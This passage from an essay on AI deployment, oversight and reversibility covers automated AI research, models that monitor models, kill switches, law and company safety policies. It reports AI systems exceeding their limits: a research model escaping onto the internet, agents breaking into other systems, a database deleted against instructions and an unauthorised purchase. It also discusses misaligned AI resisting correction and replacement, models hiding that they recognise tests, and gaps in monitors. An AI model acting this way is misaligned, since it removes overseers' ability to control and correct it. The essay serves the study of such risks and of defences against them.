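The argument works best for risks that depend on the technology people already have, such as the yearly risk of nuclear war. Other risks come from developing something new. If ten future inventions each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6% whether people develop them over ten years or a hundred. Stopping before the last few would reduce it.

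Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which acceleration is disastrous. The yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + *t*)⁻², which falls with time *t* at a rate nobody can speed up. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^0.5, the risks over all future years can add up to 2, which leaves a survival chance of e⁻², or about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the risks add up without limit and survival is impossible. They think acceleration usually raises risk only if policy fails badly or if the speed itself is dangerous.

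AI deployment may be one of these exceptions, because however fast the technology improves, engineers need time to recognise a fault, directors need time to agree on a remedy, and new dispatchers need months of training. The main result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. A company that delays one system and keeps testing it changes the order of events, because it learns about the system's safety before deploying it. The argument therefore gives little reason to skip a useful trial, but it is a serious objection to stopping all progress indefinitely at a dangerous stage.

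### When the loss has no known limit

The operator's directors might not know whether an unsound system would cost £200 million or far more. Call the loss *L*, and keep the other figures the same. The trial is better than full deployment when

*d* × *L* > 152,

and better than not deploying the system at all when

(1 − *d*) × *L* < 228.

This gives the directors ranges to work with instead of a single figure:

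| Chance that the trial exposes a fault | Deploy fully if *L* is | Run the trial if *L* is | Do neither if *L* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Below 380 | Never the best choice | Above 380 |
| 50% | Below 304 | 304–456 | Above 456 |
| 90% | Below 169 | 169–2,280 | Above 2,280 |

A larger loss makes almost any trial better than immediate deployment, but it also makes it too dangerous to rely on a trial that might miss the fault. If the loss were £20 billion, the trial would have to catch about 99% of faults to be better than giving up the system.

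If the loss has no limit, as some people argue for human extinction, the calculation can't be used to rank deploying against not deploying, because both may be infinitely bad. Any chance of missing the fault outweighs every possible benefit of deployment. But not deploying may also carry a tiny chance of unlimited loss, for example because a less careful company takes the lead, or because people go without a technology that would have prevented some other catastrophe. The directors would have to ask which choice makes the catastrophe less likely, and that takes evidence about the system and about what others would do.

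Choosing whether to deploy or wait is harder when the possible loss is unlimited than when its size is unknown. Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small. This supports caution when nobody can rule out a very large loss, but it doesn't establish how long the delay should be, and it depends on the assumption that people learn something while they wait.

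The directors may not need an exact figure for the loss either. If their trial would catch only half of all faults, they should reject both options whether the loss is £500 million or £5 billion. Neither option could become worthwhile without a better test or a cheaper way to reverse the deployment.

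## Which steps can still be prevented, and by whom

The electricity operator's directors could have refused to deploy their system, because the decision was theirs alone. A transition point is a decision that makes later reversal much harder, and six recur in accounts of lost control. AI developers decide whether to let models build the next models, have models check other models, or publish weights. Organisations that use AI decide whether to let agents act without approval, put AI in control of infrastructure, finance or weapons, or dismiss the people who could take over from it. The decisions to let models build and check other models matter most, because a fault that enters there could reach every later system.

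### Using models to build their successors

People used to choose every experiment in AI development, write the code and judge the results. As models take over these tasks, development speeds up and fewer people understand in detail how the next model was made. A developer's managers decide how much of this work to hand over, usually one task at a time and without needing outside permission.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

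In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a model leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models.

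People still make most of the decisions about what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. The suggestions from its best model in April were better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions in both tests.

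A model can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research by nearly as much. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team then works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the team would work only twice as fast. Anthropic has found that human code review now delays its work.

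Researchers disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic once estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, but newer evidence has overtaken that finding. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). Infobae's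 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

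On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a large acceleration only after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred once.

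The evidence therefore tends to arrive after the decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. In the autumn, experts still couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July, even with the company's internal data.

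Anthropic could still reverse this step by returning the work to its staff, who set the goals and haven't left. By METR's estimate, the company would lose nearly half its current pace, a large loss while competitors carry on. The staff would also take over a lot of code they didn't write. One employee Anthropic quoted hadn't personally written any code for about five months.

### How a failure could become unrecoverable

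Developers today can deal with a misaligned model by retraining it, returning to an older one or pausing. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automated research could remove all three options. The paper calls an alignment failure unrecoverable if a misaligned system is capable enough to resist correction and prevent its own replacement.

His argument begins with speed. Let *C* be a system's ability to do AI research. If the system improves its successors in proportion to its own ability, then

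d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, so *C*(*t*) = *C*₀e^(*kt*),

where *C*₀ is the ability at the start and *k* sets the pace. Growth is exponential because each improvement helps to produce the next. The computing power available for AI already doubles about every seven months, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight. Together, these trends double effective computing power every

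1 / (1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 3.7 months,

before counting any extra gain from automated researchers.

Rapid growth in AI ability leaves little time to learn from systems that people can still control. In an invented example, if engineers need a year to understand a subtle fault and AI research ability doubles every four months, the newest system will be eight times as able as the one they studied by the time they finish, and it may have inherited the fault. Anthropic lists the possibility that rare misalignment in today's models compounds as they build their successors, until people lose control.

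Lermen also expects automation to speed up capabilities work more than alignment work. A program passes its tests or fails them, so an AI researcher can try thousands of versions and keep the best. Nobody has a similarly reliable score for honesty, and a model may behave well because it recognises a test. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Mythos model during tests, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model recognised the test, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

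The argument depends on systems much more capable than people, and it includes no estimate of how likely one of them is to be misaligned. Slow experiments, limited data or a shortage of chips could also invalidate the simple equation. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion.

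### Safety research by AI

Supporters of automated safety research reply that the same cheap labour can look for faults. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run many copies of it. The case gets stronger if companies are going to automate capabilities research anyway. Suppose developers are four years from a dangerous system at today's pace, and safety researchers are four years from knowing how to control it. If AI makes only the developers four times as fast, the system arrives three years too early. If it makes both groups four times as fast, they finish together. (These figures are invented.)

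In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiment measured the share of a gap that each group of researchers closed:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap was the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. A team of AI agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If the gap ran from 60 points to 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

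The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models. Both sides can cite this result, because the agents excelled at a safety problem that has a score, while Lermen worries about safety problems that don't have one.

A misaligned AI doing safety research could produce convincing but false results. GPT-6 Astra's poorer work on tasks described as safety research is a mild warning. The case for automation is therefore strongest where people can check the answer without trusting the system that produced it. An engineer can test an agent's claim to have found a way into a company's network, but no comparable check exists for a claim that the next model has good intentions.

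Developers must also decide how much of their automated labour to devote to safety. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing to safety in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that computing is an imperfect measure, since some safety research needs more thought than hardware. But a company could reassign thousands of agents in a day, much faster than it could retrain people, which is a good reason to take the supporters seriously.

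### Giving models the work of checking models

When a model checks other models' work, people see only the cases that the checking model selects. Developers choose this arrangement for their own agents, and banks or hospitals choose it for theirs, usually because there is too much work for people to review themselves.

Lermen estimates how large the difference is. An agent on current hardware can produce about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so 10,000 agents produce about a trillion a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through about

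1,000 × 250 × 60 × 40 = 600 million words a week,

or nearly 90 million a day. On these figures, one agent working without a break writes roughly as much as a thousand people can read. Most of that text is routine and nobody needs to read all of it, but someone or something has to decide which parts matter.

Anthropic has already passed this point for much of its own work. In August it had about 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform at any one time. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. The company analysed more than a billion decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a test on past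 changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on the company's website.

The low rate of blocked actions doesn't show how much the monitor misses. People can estimate that by planting known misbehaviour and seeing how much the monitor catches, or by reviewing a random sample of the actions it allowed. If a fraction *f* of those actions is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*f*. If reviewers read 300 actions and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are bad, though that could still be almost ten million in a billion. To have the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 are bad, they would have to read 30,000 actions without finding a bad one, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

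One company can manage 1,000 hours of reading, so random checks are practical even at this scale. However, they reveal only faults that a person would recognise, and reviewers who find nothing for months tend to stop looking carefully. Lermen points out that this complacency is well documented in other automated work.

To reverse this step, the company would have to cut the number of agents until people could follow what the agents did, losing most of the speed that automation brought. Hiring more reviewers would not reverse it. The company would give up much less by keeping a group of people who regularly test the monitors and have the authority to stop the agents.

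### Publishing weights

A model's developer usually decides alone whether to publish its weights, though a government could forbid publication. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Before publishing, the developer can test what the model can do, including with its safeguards removed, but not what people will later build with it.

Companies have already released open models that are only about four months behind the best closed ones. But each new level of ability requires a separate decision about whether to release it openly, so developers and governments can still prevent the release of the first open model that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon.

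### Letting agents act without approval

An agent that needs approval proposes an action and waits. Without that requirement, people learn about a mistake only after it has happened. A developer sets the defaults, but in practice whoever installs the agent often decides whether to require approval, and that may be a single employee who is tired of approving actions.

People deciding whether to let an agent act without approval can have good evidence, because earlier approvals leave a record. If staff have reviewed 5,000 proposed refunds and changed two, a shop has some basis for letting the agent issue small refunds by itself. The record provides little evidence about unusual situations, and it's useless if staff approved all the proposals without reading them.

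Technically, an owner can restore human approval by changing a setting, but the work of approving grows with the number of actions. If people had to approve each of the billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed in August, at ten seconds each, the company would need about 17,000 full-time staff. An owner can avoid most of that work by requiring approval only for actions that nobody could undo, such as sending data to outsiders, deleting backups or signing contracts. Some companies already let agents do much more than this without approval. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems while working without a person's approval for each step.

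### Infrastructure, finance and weapons

In power grids, banking and the military, a fault in an AI system can do great damage before anyone stops it, and switching it off can do damage too. Regulators limit what grid operators and banks can decide, while armed forces face much less outside scrutiny.

An operator can first let the system make recommendations while people stay in control, then compare its choices with theirs. This works well for ordinary days but reveals little about how the system would handle a cyberattack or a once-in-twenty-years storm, when its decisions would matter most. A bank faces the same problem, since a year of calm markets doesn't show how its trading system would behave in a crash, or how it would interact with competitors' systems.

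Finance has gone furthest in giving authority to automated systems, and automated trading is long established there. It is unclear how far other sectors have gone, because adoption surveys don't record what authority a system has. An owner can reverse a deployment only if it has kept trained people and equipment that can work without the system. Armed forces would also want proof that their adversaries were reversing their own deployments.

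### Dismantling the human fallback

Employers decide whether to replace workers with AI one vacancy at a time, and most need no permission. If the work takes years to learn, reversing the decision also takes years, because new workers have to be trained. Employers can test whether their remaining staff could still do the work by switching the AI system off for a day, but this test seems less necessary with each month that the system works well.

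Early evidence from customer service and colonoscopy is mixed on whether relying on AI erodes people's skills, and in most professions this loss can still be prevented. A regulator could require an electricity operator to keep a minimum number of practised dispatchers, much as aviation authorities require pilots to practise emergency procedures.

| Transition point | Who decides | Evidence available at the time | How far it had gone by December 2026 | What reversal would take |
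|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models build their successors | The developer | Internal measures, often late | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research; none is fully autonomous | Returning work to staff and losing speed to rivals |
| Models check models | The developer or user | Planted faults and random samples | Automated monitors check every agent action on Anthropic's main platform | Running far fewer agents |
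| Publishing weights | The developer | Tests before release | Open models are about four months behind | Impossible for released models |
| Agents act without approval | Whoever sets the permissions | Records of earlier approvals | Common inside AI companies | A changed setting, plus staff to approve actions |
| AI controls infrastructure, finance or weapons | Operators, regulators and armed forces | Trial runs beside people, which rarely include a crisis | Furthest in finance | Trained people and independent equipment |
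| Dismantling the fallback | The employer | Drills without the system | Early and uneven | Months or years of training |

### What the law can stop beforehand

A government can forbid a deployment until the owner has met some condition, or it can punish and correct afterwards. If the deployment cannot be undone, only a prior condition can prevent the harm directly, although the threat of a penalty may make people more careful.

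The European Union's AI Act bans some uses outright and requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to assess them before anyone puts them into service. The high-risk list includes safety components in electricity supply and systems that judge people's creditworthiness. Users of high-risk systems must be able to intervene and stop them. If the electricity operator were in Europe, these high-risk rules would be the part of the law most likely to apply to it, but its supplier would carry out the assessment without an outside inspector.

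These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An operator can therefore deploy in December 2026, before the rules apply.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test for serious risks and report serious incidents, but not to get a licence. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses. A recall works for a model on the developer's own computers but not for published weights. The Act also exempts military systems and largely doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own research. It therefore gives regulators little control over a developer's decision to let models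 build their successors.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what happens inside the companies. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally, and send the state summaries of their assessments. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified on that ground. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives it no power to refuse a deployment.

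New York came closer to creating such a power. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties similar to California's, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

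The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Six technology companies signed it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might persuade a board to delay a model, but the board could also ignore the advice without breaking any law.

| Measure | Power before deployment | Power afterwards | Status in December 2026 |
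|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | Forbids them | Fines | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Requires an assessment, usually by the supplier | Orders to correct or withdraw | Main duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Requires tests but no licence | Restriction, recall and fines | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Requires disclosure | Penalties | In force |
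| New York, RAISE Act | Requires disclosure | Penalties | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls | None | Signed in September 2026 |

None of these measures requires an AI company to get permission before it automates its research or hands oversight to models, so for now those two decisions belong almost entirely to the companies. Governments could add such a requirement, and disclosure laws at least give governments more information about when it might be needed.

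### Aguirre's proposal to close the gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to act much earlier. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot can be general while a person directs each step. A system with all three could replace people altogether, and he thinks nobody could control one that far surpassed humans. He wants humanity to "close the gates" to such systems and build powerful tools instead.

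He proposes that governments first track the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, then set hard limits on both. The limit on training would restrict how capable a model could become, and the limit on operation would restrict how fast it could work. Because only a few companies make the specialised chips, governments could enforce the limits through those companies, partly with security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. The most dangerous systems would need guarantees of safety before anyone developed or deployed them.

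Such limits would apply before most of the transition points, including the automation of research, and wouldn't depend on detecting misalignment in a finished model. Aguirre leaves open building more powerful systems later, but he wants humanity to choose them deliberately, after learning how to build and govern them safely.

A fixed limit on computing power would weaken as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, the estimate Lermen cites, developers would need only 1/64 as much after four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and companies would oppose each reduction. Computing power is also a poor measure of autonomy. Someone can turn a general tool into an agent by writing a program that feeds its answers back to it as new tasks, so the distinction between tools and the systems Aguirre fears may be hard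 to maintain.

A country that obeyed the limits would need to know that others did too. Anthropic supports having the option of a coordinated pause, but warns that companies can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. Earlier arms agreements took decades of building trust and developing inspection methods. Aguirre relies on the chip supply, which partly solves the problem because new chips are much easier to count than training runs, but governments would still have to find the chips already in use.

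Others object that people would lose the benefits of more autonomous systems. Aguirre believes tools can deliver most of the benefits in medicine and science, but testing this would require knowing what more autonomous systems would have achieved. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument against stopping at a dangerous stage also applies if today's systems already carry a continuing risk. It is weaker against a temporary limit that people use to make those systems safer.

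Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties. Around then, Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later it could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. To keep the three properties apart, governments would now have to restrict systems that companies are already using to build the next ones.

Aguirre says the main thing missing is political will, and expects it to come from wider recognition of the danger. The White House showed little political will in September 2026, when Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). A later government could decide differently, but it would have fewer transition points left at which to act.

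## How to keep a way back

Even if governments never impose the limits Aguirre wants, whoever approves a deployment can make it easier to undo. Most ways of doing so take much less effort before the system starts work than after people depend on it.

### Limit what the system can reach

Nobody knows which abilities would let an AI system escape control, or how much of each it would need. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, which an owner can do today. The deployment context is where the system works and its task there. Affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as internet access or a connection to a bank account. Permissions determine what it may do with those means. For example, a system with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish them.

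The owner considers the context first. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and spread through other systems before anyone could respond. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefit. The owner then asks whether the task requires each affordance and what else the system could do with it. Permissions should allow only what the task needs.

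The hypothetical electricity operator might have applied the framework like this (the figures are invented):

| | Limit on the balancing system | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A public grid is high-stakes, so the system begins by advising dispatchers in one district | Most of the early savings |
| Affordances | It can read meters and weather forecasts and send instructions to power stations, but has no internet access, email or purchasing account | Staff must sign contracts themselves |
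| Permissions | A dispatcher must approve any change that moves a supplier's weekly share of output by more than two percentage points | Some speed, and a dispatcher's time on every shift |

The approval rule might have exposed the favoured suppliers years earlier. But a system that moved their share by one percentage point a week would never trigger the rule, so the operator would also need a limit on the total change since deployment.

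Denying a system the means to do something is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to. Stix and colleagues cite an AI that deleted an entire database after being told not to change the code. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase. OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying, but it couldn't have bought anything without the user's payment details.

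These limits make a system less useful, so its users will want to relax them, and a more capable system might persuade users to do so. Stix and colleagues advise reviewing the limits at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes. The limits are failing if the reviews only ever add permissions.

### Write down when to go ahead and when to withdraw

Directors can decide before deployment what would count as a serious fault, when they don't yet have savings to protect. The electricity operator's directors might agree to extend the system to a second district only if dispatchers have run the first district without it for a full day in the past three months. They might also agree to start withdrawing the system if a supplier's share spends a month five points above what a simple cost calculation predicts, and nobody can explain the gap within another two weeks.

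Without the two-week deadline, the system would keep running for as long as people disagreed about the cause. OpenAI now has a similar rule for its research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

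A rule for stopping an AI system when a condition is breached will sometimes stop a sound one, which is its main drawback. The rule has failed if people rewrite a condition when they are about to breach it, or if the person named to stop the system turns out to need someone else's permission.

### Require a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the people who want to deploy a system rather than on its critics.

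*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for developers of the most advanced models, but not for companies that build products on those models. A developer's case wouldn't be enough for the electricity operator in any event, because the developer can't know how many dispatchers the operator will keep. The operator's own case might claim that it can withdraw the system without lasting harm. That claim would depend on four others:

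- Monitoring would reveal a serious fault within two months.
- The directors would act on it within one.
- The remaining staff could run the grid.
- The system couldn't damage equipment in the meantime.

If the directors are 95% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, they can be only

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

sure of all four. A general assurance that the system is safe would hide this. The directors can also see where evidence would help most. A drill would test the claim about staff, and planted faults would test the one about monitoring.

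Writing a good safety case takes specialists weeks or months, and an update to the system can invalidate it overnight. A case that still describes last year's model has failed. A review process that never rejects a case has also failed, because people are probably writing cases to justify decisions they have already made.

### Extend use in stages

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model passes through research, use by employees and release to customers, with a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. Alignment matters more later, when the model has access to more systems.

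The operator could extend its system one district at a time and check before each step that it could still undo the deployment. In the earlier example, with a 15-month delay and a 24-month window, it should stop expanding after the ninth month unless it has shortened the delay or slowed the growth of the reversal cost.

Staged deployment delays both the savings and the benefits to customers. If every stage begins on its originally planned date, the reviews probably aren't affecting the decision.

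### Delay actions that nobody can undo

Partnership on AI classifies an agent's actions as irreversible when they transfer money, delete or overwrite data, or send messages. Work in a test environment is reversible. When an agent acts through another company's software, reversing the action may depend on that company.

An owner can often keep such an action reversible for a while. A storage system can retain deleted files for 30 days, an email can wait in a queue, and a contract can include a period in which either side may cancel. The delay must be longer than the time people need to find a bad action and stop it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to assess the most serious alerts. A message held for less than an hour could therefore go out while staff were still assessing the alert.

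Some work can't be delayed. For example, an instruction to a power station is useless an hour late, so the operator would have to limit the size of each change instead. Where a delay is possible, it slows the work and annoys users. The delay has stopped working if staff release everything in the queue unread, or if most actions have become exempt from it.

### Keep a fallback and practise using it

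*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that AI developers set clear procedures for escalating an alarm and test them in regular exercises. The electricity operator needs exercises too, because the dispatchers it still employs may no longer be able to do the job.

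The operator could begin by switching the system off in one district for a day, ready to switch it back on if the dispatchers struggle. It would record how quickly they took over, how many people they needed and what went wrong. Later drills could take place in winter, when demand is high, and without notice.

Managers may overestimate what a run of successful drills proves. If the fallback fails with probability *p* in each drill, the chance of twelve successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹², which falls to 5% only when *p* is about 22%. A fallback that fails one time in five could therefore still pass every monthly drill for a year. Success in one district also does not show that there are enough dispatchers to cover all districts at once.

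Keeping twenty dispatchers at a hypothetical £60,000 each costs £1.2 million a year. In the earlier calculation, the ability to reverse the deployment was worth up to £6 million to the operator, enough to pay the dispatchers for five years. A larger possible loss would justify spending more. Managers should worry if each drill takes longer than the last, if the same two veterans do most of the work, or if the drill keeps getting postponed.

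### Measure how long withdrawal takes

OpenAI was slow to stop the research model that got onto the internet in September 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected the escape and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

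In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that authorises research jobs to use the company's models. Each time a job requests output from a model, the computers running the model check with Control Room that the job may continue. Once Control Room receives an order to stop a job, the job loses access to further output within 35 seconds, even if its own program doesn't cooperate. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that if Control Room breaks down, the computers refuse all requests.

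CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives. If an alert and the decision that follows each take their full 30 minutes, the switch accounts for about 1% of the total delay. The article also says that OpenAI has published no independent test results.

Refusing all requests after a breakdown is sensible for research, where an interruption causes only delay. On a power grid it could cause a blackout, so the operator's system would have to hand control to people or to a simpler program. The operator should also measure how long it takes to get the grid running normally without the system, which in the original story would have taken five months. The time it takes to switch the system off is only part of this. Measuring the full time means interrupting work that is going well.

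### How the companies' own conditions have held

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes AI companies' policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. The companies can revise these policies as they learn more about the risks, so they could also weaken a condition when following it becomes burdensome.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic removed such a condition in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The case for the change is that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. The same problem kept the two insurers from withdrawing their faulty systems.

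The case against it is that the new condition will rarely require a pause, because the leading American companies are so close together. A pledge that lapses under competition also does little to reassure a rival that is deciding whether to stop first, and this kind of trust matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic still delayed its next model in November, after giving up the pledge, but outsiders can't count on a company to pause when it hasn't promised to.

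OpenAI kept its requirement for safeguards and has since applied it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as the framework required. It did so more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical designation, so the possibility alone was enough to trigger these precautions.

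OpenAI released Astra in September but at first limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company considered this safe enough. The company's researchers built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the test during which agents had attacked Hugging Face. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defence.

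OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which other safeguards would have to catch. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI's management makes the final decision. The framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk doesn't rise. Critics had already accused OpenAI of rushing. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that safety remained a priority. Its pauses and delays in 2026 suggest it has since become more willing to take its time.

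More fundamentally, OpenAI had set the threshold too high to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, and OpenAI had not designated any model Critical at the time. Its monitoring didn't yet cover every training run and test in which models could use tools. The company later deactivated the unreleased model, and by 18 August it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A stopping condition based on a model's capabilities therefore needs a second condition that requires a stop after the model causes a serious incident, even if it is below the capability threshold.

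On 29 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The company said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI develops unexpected complexity at each new level of ability. The guidelines also recommended tamper-proof records of what agents do, but they didn't cover deployment inside or outside the company.

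Raj reports that six weeks later, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The company may have worked quickly, or these cases may be much less demanding than an aircraft manufacturer's. Outsiders would have to read some of the cases to know which.

### Safety as the control of irreversibility

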